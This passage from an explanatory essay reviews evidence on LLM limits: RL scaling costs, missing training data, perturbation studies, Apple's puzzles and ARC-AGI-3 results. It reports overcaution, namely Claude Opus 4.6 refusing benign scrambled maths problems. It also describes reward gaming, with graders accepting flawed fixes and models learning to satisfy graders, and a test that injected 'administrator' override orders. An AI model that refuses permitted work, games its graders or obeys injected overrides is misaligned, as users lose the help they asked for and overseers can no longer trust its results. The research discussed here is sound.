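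The multiplier is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that Ord read it from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the computation axis. It also cites experiments in which each tenfold increase in computation improved scores more than twice as much with a better algorithm as with a standard one. If that held for the largest models, one GPT-sized step would take about 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much. By Ord's energy figure, such a run would still use an enormous 150 terawatt-hours, but that is less than two days of the world's electricity.

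Nobody has shown that the improvement holds at that scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reviews the experiments and notes that they used a single mathematics dataset and mostly one 8-billion-parameter model. The electricity claim is therefore a fair warning about scaling up the methods of 2024, but weak evidence about what better methods could achieve by 2032.

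Ord also argues that much of the benefit comes from letting models write longer answers, about 30 times as long in one example, which costs money every time somebody uses them. Epoch AI agrees that this cost is real, but estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a thirtyfold increase in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the cheaper models' abilities.

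### Work without a cheap check

Mathematics and programming are unusual because answers can be checked quickly and there are plenty of problems to practise on. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that companies lack the data to let models practise most other work. The web has a lot of writing about how to run a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is different because the code on the web is the work itself.

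He thinks more efficient learning would not help where the relevant data does not exist. He also doubts that companies can simulate it. A simulated customer can only have the preferences its designers give it, while real customers show what they want by what they buy. Feedback on such work is also slow. A program can run a set of tests in minutes, but a company may need a year to find out whether a business plan worked.

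Even a check that is easy to run may reward the wrong thing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. SWE-bench tests models on fixing faults in real software. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

Developers can replace a single correct answer with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. For a legal memo, another model might check whether the memo cites the governing case, states the deadline and answers the client's question. Ten independent yes-or-no criteria could provide up to ten bits of feedback, which would also reduce the inefficiency Ord describes. But the grader has to recognise good work, and the model being trained will learn to satisfy whatever the grader rewards. Rubrics are therefore better suited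 to work that experts can judge by reading it than to work whose quality depends on what happens afterwards.

Companies also pay people to build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. Reed says an engineer at Mechanize, a company that sells these environments, spends a week building one to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. If that week costs $10,000, $1 billion buys 100,000 environments. Spending on that scale is plausible, since SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* predicts that companies will spend many billions on this kind of training. Epoch AI reports that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into fields beyond mathematics and programming.

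Whether 100,000 environments would be enough depends on transfer, or how much practice on one task improves performance on others. If an environment for one company's accounts also teaches a model to handle most other companies' accounts, a few thousand environments might cover a profession. If each environment corrects only the failure it was built for, even 100,000 would leave large gaps.

The evidence for broad transfer is weak. The circuit experiment shows that a model can apply a learned operation to new variables and to a closely related case, but that is still the same kind of task. Muennighoff and colleagues got a broader gain in reasoning from computer code, but through pre-training, not practice with rewards. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning carries over widely. He infers from the effort companies put into separate environments that they don't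 expect it to. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company might pay for direct practice even when transfer works fairly well.

Reed argues against the idea that AI could become better than people at everything soon after it automates AI research, without leaving the data centre. He thinks companies can get the missing data by putting models to work across the economy and persuading customers to share the results. His argument is therefore a reason to expect slow and uneven progress outside programming, but it doesn't rule out AGI by 2032. It would be stronger if models must practise every job separately, and weaker if they can learn on the job as people do.

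Practice on checkable tasks therefore shifts the data limit more than it removes it. In mathematics and programming, progress now depends more on computation and a supply of hard problems than on human-written text. In most other work, developers need realistic tasks and reliable ways to judge the results. Companies can produce more of both by paying experts and deploying their models, so Epoch AI's 2028 date for running out of text is a poor guide to when developers will have enough. The number of tasks they need depends on how well a model performs on tasks that differ from those it has practised.

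## What happens when a familiar problem is slightly changed?

Researchers use perturbation tests to measure how well a model's skills transfer between similar problems. They take a problem that a model can solve, change a detail that should not affect its difficulty, and compare accuracy on the two versions. A large drop in accuracy supports the central premise of the argument from errors, that LLMs fail on changed problems where people succeed.

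### Skill or memory

You can't tell from a single score whether a model solved the problems or remembered the answers. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are public. People post the questions and discuss the answers online, and crawlers collect those pages for training datasets, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can delete exact copies of test questions from their training text, but translations and paraphrases are harder to find. Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, says in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* (2026) that benchmarks tend to leak into training data and that later models then learn to game them.

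Suppose a model can work out a share *s* of the questions and remembers the answers to a share *m* of the rest. Then:

original score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

Two models can both score 90% on a test, one by solving 90% of the questions and the other by solving 50% and remembering the answers to four-fifths of the rest. Changing the numbers in every question makes the remembered answers useless, so the first model would still score 90% but the second would drop to 50%.

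This comparison works only if the changed questions are as hard as the originals. Changing 12 apples to 13 in a word problem barely affects its difficulty, but in harder mathematics new numbers can stop terms from cancelling and make the calculation much longer. Small drops in score may also be due to chance. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score below 87% or above 93% about a quarter of the time.

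In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on over a thousand new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but the leading models of the time lost very little. Contamination had therefore inflated some models' scores, but it explained little of the best models' success at school mathematics.

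### Decoding improbable sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that LLMs' training should cause. One of their 11 tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, A becomes N. The same method decodes any message, so a person who can decode one sentence can presumably decode another.

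The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words in each sentence. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it appears over 100 times as often on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

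When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, it got 99.9% right. This is evidence against the objection that ciphers put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because it reads tokens instead of letters. A more important qualification is that they mostly asked for an answer without any working. They claimed that LLMs do worse on improbable text and rare tasks, but explicitly did not claim that LLMs can't handle them.

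In 2024 the same team tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which is trained on checkable tasks and writes out its working before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had on the most probable, but the gap between the two kinds of sentence had not narrowed.

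The disadvantage on rare tasks, by contrast, almost disappeared. o1 was right 100% of the time when it made acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, which is a much less common task. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made harder ones. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones.

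### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time. When the question named the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time.

Web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The trained models could not say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. But they could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so the failure lies in recalling facts from training. A model that finds the right web page before answering can largely avoid this failure.

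The likely cause is that these models learn to predict text in one direction. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of…" makes the title more probable after the name, but not the name more probable after the title. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) point out that the reversal curse does not affect BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They also cite Olga Golovneva and colleagues, who argue that scaling alone won't solve the problem. A few facts appear very often in large bodies of text, but most are rare, so many will appear in only one order however much text a developer collects.

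Song and colleagues still class the reversal curse as a fundamental failure of LLMs, but the studies they cite on it date from 2023 and 2024. Those studies are weak evidence about how often the leading models of 2026 make this mistake in practice.

### Base 9 and the small kiwis

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on 11 familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because each column adds up to nine once the carry is included. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. The models kept some ability under most of the unfamiliar rules, so they were doing more than reciting answers, but their scores fell consistently.

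In a similar test in the o1 study, the model multiplied by 7/5 and added 31 about as well as it converted temperatures. This suggests that practice and writing out the steps had removed much of the difficulty, at least for simple arithmetic.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Average accuracy fell by between 0.3% and 9.2% across more than 20 models, and the best models' accuracy barely changed.

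Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on problems like this fell by 17.5% for o1-preview and by about 65% for the worst-affected model, a small one from Microsoft.

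*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, with irrelevant sentences added on the same subject as the question. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored 98.0% on the originals and 96.6% with the added sentences. GPT-4o-mini, an older model not trained to reason at length, dropped from 89.3% to 68.3%. The added sentences were different from Apple's, and perhaps easier to ignore, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Even so, a small reasoning model in 2026 handled the kind of distraction that had led the best models to make mistakes two years earlier.

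### Why training on prediction would cause these errors

McCoy and colleagues explain the cipher results with Bayes' rule. A model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as text. In a cipher, the first factor should determine the answer, because only one sentence fits. But a model's estimate of the fit is imprecise, so the second factor can influence the answer.

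Suppose the correct sentence seems to fit the message ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common. The model will favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. If it works through the message letter by letter, the correct sentence might seem to fit 10,000 times as well, and the model will favour it by 100 to 1. This would explain why o1 did so much better than GPT-4 while remaining sensitive to probability. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that it does so internally.

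The explanation also predicts the difficulty with base 9, because the web contains far more arithmetic in base 10. It fits the errors with irrelevant clauses too, because nearly every number in a textbook problem belongs in the calculation, so solutions that use all of them are more common. It gives less reason to expect a drop when only the numbers change, since a problem about 44 kiwis is about as common as one about 47. Contamination explains those drops better. The reversal curse also follows from training on prediction, but mainly because the model learns to predict text in one direction, rather than because of how common the text is.

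McCoy and colleagues made three of their predictions before the experiments: that models would do worse on rare tasks, on improbable answers and, to a lesser degree, on improbable inputs. That makes their explanation more convincing than one devised to fit the results. But it predicts only which of two tasks will be harder. Scores of 60% and 20% would fit the theory, as would 99.9% and 99.5%. McCoy and colleagues also expected training for reasoning to help, and it did. A sceptic can therefore use the theory to predict where the remaining errors will be, but not to set a limit on how rare they can become.

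### Tests from 2026

Many of the failures in Song and colleagues' February survey come from small changes. Models can change their answers when researchers shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question, rename the variables in a program or reword a moral dilemma. Models also often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini can pass many standard tests of whether they understand what someone else believes, but changing the details of a test's story can still lead them to answer incorrectly.

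Peiyang Song told Live Science that scaling alone is unlikely to fix all these failures, though he also said that LLMs are "clearly part of the AGI picture". The survey is good evidence that the failures are varied and widespread. It is less useful for judging how fast they are disappearing, because it mixes results from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with those from newer models. The survey recommends keeping a permanent collection of known failures and testing each new model on it. Until someone does this, the list of failures can grow even while models improve.

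Two later studies tested changes in wording, mostly on small or cheap models. For *Prompt PerturbAItions*, published in May, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single polite, random or insulting word to the end of 900 questions. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 24.4% of the unchanged questions right and 15.6% of those that ended in strong profanity. GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, dropped only from 64.7% to 62.0%, and did slightly worse with a random word such as "banana".

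The models in this experiment had to answer in a single token, so they could not work through the problem first. When Shimgekar and colleagues let them answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The result is therefore a reason for caution about small models that must answer immediately, but it is weak evidence about a leading model that has time to think.

Golsefid tested a wider range of changes, using 4,473 variants of the GSM-Symbolic problems. The scores below give more weight to variants that changed more of the text, except in the first and last rows.

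| Version of the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Reworded | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Impossible premise | 7–8% | 7–8% | 7–8% | 47% |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording and irrelevant sentences well. They did worse with conflicting instructions, but these included orders, supposedly from an administrator, to override the task. Obeying such an order may sometimes be right, so the drop is poor evidence of faulty reasoning.

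The result for impossible premises is more troubling. The correct response was to point out that the question made no sense, but the models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Golsefid had told them to return a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this. Yet under the same instruction they recognised questions with missing information 92% to 95% of the time, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. General ability didn't help, since Phi-4-mini, the weakest model at ordinary problems, did best. None of the four was a leading model in August 2026, and another model graded the responses to questions with impossible premises, so the test is worth repeating with stronger models and human graders.

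Larger models were better at recovering from mistakes in a partly finished solution. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors such as "9 × 4 = 15" and asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2, to complete the solution. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and larger ones far less. Changing the units halfway through, for example from minutes to seconds, still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. The smaller losses in larger models count against the premise that scaling never fixes this kind of fragility, though spotting an error in a given solution is different from applying a skill to a new problem.

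### Patching and the strongest models

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, says that AI companies pay people to write examples that fix known weaknesses in their models. If he is right, a model could pass an old perturbation test without having become more general. Song and colleagues report that training on varied versions of problems makes models more robust to those variations, but this takes a lot of computation and covers only a limited range of subjects. Researchers have similarly reduced the reversal curse by adding reversed versions of facts to the training text.

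On a published test, a patched model and a generally better one can get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers need a test the developer could not have trained for. They can invent a new kind of change after the model's release, or write new problems and keep them secret. A patched model should do well on the old changes but badly on the new ones, while a model with the underlying skill should do about equally well on both.

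In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, published in April, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways. For example, they spelled every word backwards, interleaved two problems word by word, or wrote the text in a zigzag on a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and they told the models exactly how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, but for the five models with openly available parameters, average accuracy across the changes fell by up to 54%, and accuracy on some changes fell by as much as 100%.

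The success of the two closed models is evidence of a more general improvement, because it's unlikely that anyone had patched them for these particular combinations of puzzle and mathematics. The test is a limited measure of mathematical skill, because the AIME problems, from 2024 and 2025, were public, and a model that decoded a few words might have recognised the rest. The open models' failures may exaggerate their weakness at reasoning, since Golikov and colleagues counted any answer still unfinished at 32,000 tokens as wrong.

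Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly, but because it refused to answer many of the disguised problems. People sometimes use scrambled text to get harmful requests past a model's safety training, so the refusals may be a side effect of that training. A refusal is still a failure for anyone who needs the answer, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the problems unchanged but asked models to solve several in one answer, and scored only the last. Every open model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The closed models held up better. The researchers think a model's earlier working interferes with its later answers, and suggest that future models should clear that working between steps. If they are right, the fault is in how models handle long answers,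 and examples aimed at particular questions would not fix it.

Strong models can still fail on new variants of hard math problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (July 2026), Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues announced a competition to predict when a model that solves a problem will fail on variants of it. They are turning 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them never before published on the internet, into templates. One template is a problem about finding a length in a triangle, and a program computes the correct answer for any suitable side lengths. They report that such variants can systematically mislead GPT-5.2, a Gemini Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen.

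This is the best evidence that models near the frontier still have the weakness, and developers could not have patched failures on the unpublished problems in advance. But Štefánik and colleagues are looking for variants that mislead models, and they leave out cases where the result is unclear. Their examples show that the failures exist, but can't be used to estimate how often they would occur if the numbers were changed at random. New side lengths can also make a geometry problem harder to calculate, so some of the errors may be arithmetic.

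It is also hard to tell in advance which correct answers are fragile. Štefánik and colleagues trained simple programs to predict this from the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The better one used signs of the model's confidence and was right 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra. The results up to GPT-5.4 suggest that developers have done more than fix specific known failures, but that the underlying weakness remains. In 2024, an irrelevant remark about small kiwis could mislead the best models available. By 2026, the clearest failures of strong models were on olympiad mathematics, while the failures on school problems came mainly from smaller models. Each generation has become reliable on problems where its predecessors were fragile, and researchers have then found the same fragility on harder problems.

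A patch doesn't count towards AGI defined by learning ability, because people supplied the missing skill, but enough patches might suffice for AGI defined by the work it can do. Companies also have a good way to find failures. Nanni told Live Science that now that people use these models every day, "usage itself becomes a kind of benchmark". Users will quickly expose failures on common tasks, but failures on rare tasks, where a system trained to predict text should be weakest, take longer to find. Patching is therefore better suited to routine work such as processing invoices than to jobs like diagnosing rare diseases, where the unusual case matters most.

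## How do models fare on puzzles made to be new to them?

A puzzle that a model's training hasn't prepared it for is a harder test than a familiar problem with a few details changed. Sceptics have relied on two sets of puzzles in particular. Researchers at Apple made four old puzzles longer until models failed, while Chollet and ARC Prize publish new puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover.

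### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

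To move *n* discs, the player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has:

2^*n* − 1 moves

Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of checkers on a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules, and a program checked every move.

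Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on short puzzles, but past a certain length their accuracy dropped to about zero. Claude solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time. With seven discs it succeeded less than 80% of the time, and with eight it almost never did. The models also began to write out less reasoning as the puzzles approached the length at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

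Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Surprisingly, they still failed at about the same length as before. Iman Mirzadeh told Marcus that the team's complaint was that the models' working was "not logical and intelligent", not merely that the models had limits, since people have them too.

A long solution gives a model more chances to slip, but slips at a constant rate would not cause such a sudden drop. Suppose a model completes the 127 moves for seven discs 80% of the time. Its chance of completing 255 moves should then be:

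0.8^(255/127) ≈ 64%

Claude's actual success rate was close to zero. With eight discs, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40, so each move had become less reliable in the longer puzzle. Removing the randomness from how DeepSeek-R1 picks its tokens lowered its success rate at eight discs from 18% to zero, so that randomness was not the cause either.

### Replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the tests were at fault. One objection was that models reach their token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for about 12 discs. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites one that ended its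 list "to avoid making this too long". That could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning. Apple's revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also re-tested the models on two of the puzzles, gives a limit of 2*k* − 1 pairs for a boat that holds *k* people, when *k* is below four. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but Apple had tested six or more and marked the models wrong. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles. The models had mostly failed much earlier, at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

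That early failure is harder to dismiss than the one at eight discs. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are much rarer on the web than Tower of Hanoi solutions. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of moves, which fits McCoy's finding that models do worse on rare tasks.

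Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the test to an exam in which students must solve integrals by hand, because a teacher can't learn what a student understands from an answer produced by software. Their reply is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out a procedure unaided, but it matters less to whether an AI system can do a job, because the system can run programs as people do.

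Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, but he says they usually fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't limit a computer. Even so, failing to solve that puzzle in the head is a poor example of a non-human-like error. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles, so the models' failure at River Crossing also lacks a proper human comparison.

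Later work confirmed the narrower finding that models struggle to carry out long procedures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Even with an exact rule for choosing each move, their accuracy collapsed as the list of moves grew longer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar collapse in OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on circuit problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten problems at the shallowest depth and Opus solved six. On much deeper problems, accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% when a model could write and run code.

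These results support Apple's claim that language models are unreliable at long, exact procedures, even when they have the instructions. They don't support the broader claim that such problems are beyond a system built around a language model. They are also weak evidence about new problems, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science.

### How the ARC puzzles work

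Chollet designed his puzzles so that a solver could not rely on having seen them before. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every area enclosed by a green outline with yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and ARC Prize intends them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*).

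ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available controls, such as arrow keys or clicks. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do to them or how to complete a level. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player has learned with something new.

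One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze. The player has to find out first how to move through it, then how to deal with guards, and then how to get past moving patrols. A person might press an arrow key, see which square shifts, and conclude that it is the player's piece. The guards and patrols have their own rules, which the player can learn only by acting and watching what changes.

The benchmark has 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 are private games for a competition. About 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not choose for puzzle skill, tried the games. People solved every game, though not everyone could necessarily solve all of them.

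The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level where people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, which earns the model 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In the current version, a model that uses fewer actions than people can score up to 115% on a level. A total of 1% could therefore come from a model that solved almost nothing, or from one that solved everything with ten times as many actions as people.

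### The scores up to late 2026

ARC-AGI-1 lasted the longest. Performance stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. Models have improved much faster on the two newer versions:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
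| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores all come from ARC Prize's standard test conditions.

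The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but in September ARC Prize used the median of the players who completed each level. An easier baseline raises every model's score. But ARC Prize's figure for Opus 4.6 rose only from 0.25% at launch to 0.50% after revision, far too small a change to explain the rise to 62.7%.

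Most of the progress came in a few months. Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months later. He thought anyone extrapolating from those scores would expect models to master the benchmark by the end of the year.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The size of the advance would depend on the test conditions, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with a different setup from the one in the table. TecStudio also reported that users were complaining of faults in the new model, so a perfect score on these games evidently doesn't make a model reliable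 at everything else.

Systems with far less computation do much worse. In the ARC Prize competition, a program has to play the private games within nine hours on one graphics chip, without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 under these conditions in November.

### What a harness changes

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the grid, sends its chosen action to the game, and controls how much of the game's history the model sees on each turn. It may also supply tools, such as a way to run code, and break the work into separate steps.

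ARC Prize tests models in two harnesses and labels them separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own features for managing context, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories so that the model can continue from them.

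The harness makes a very large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its Standard score with reasoning at maximum. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

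OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in ARC Prize's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its earlier working was preserved. Its overall score was 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in ARC Prize's test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI claims a threefold one, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

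The Standard harness is for comparing models, since all of them play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed there. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a paying customer gets. It also allows a better comparison with people in one respect, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, as if both came from the same test. The comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

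A harness can also contain so much human knowledge of a game that the score is a poor measure of the model's ability. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark and accepts general settings available to every customer. The Provider Adapter meets that condition, so Astra's 99.9% is a different kind of result from Opus 4.6's 97.1%.

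### A lasting gap or a temporary one?

Someone who still doubts near-term AGI can argue that the ARC tests revealed a lasting weakness, and that developers have raised scores one format at a time without fixing it. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on the first two versions but 7.8% on the third. If its success on the earlier puzzles had come from a general ability to learn rules, one might expect a higher score on the third version.

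Some evidence suggests that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The company could therefore have used similar games in training, although it has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It output the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

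The other reading is that the gap was never a lasting one. Part of it came from the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol did several times better once it could keep its working. Another part may have come from difficulty reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible, and people lost the advantage they had previously had in number of steps. This evidence is rough, because some of the puzzles are spatial and lose part of their difficulty as text. The Decoder took the 97.1% result to mean that perception was not the obstacle, but a harness built by hand for one game may handle much of the perception for the model.

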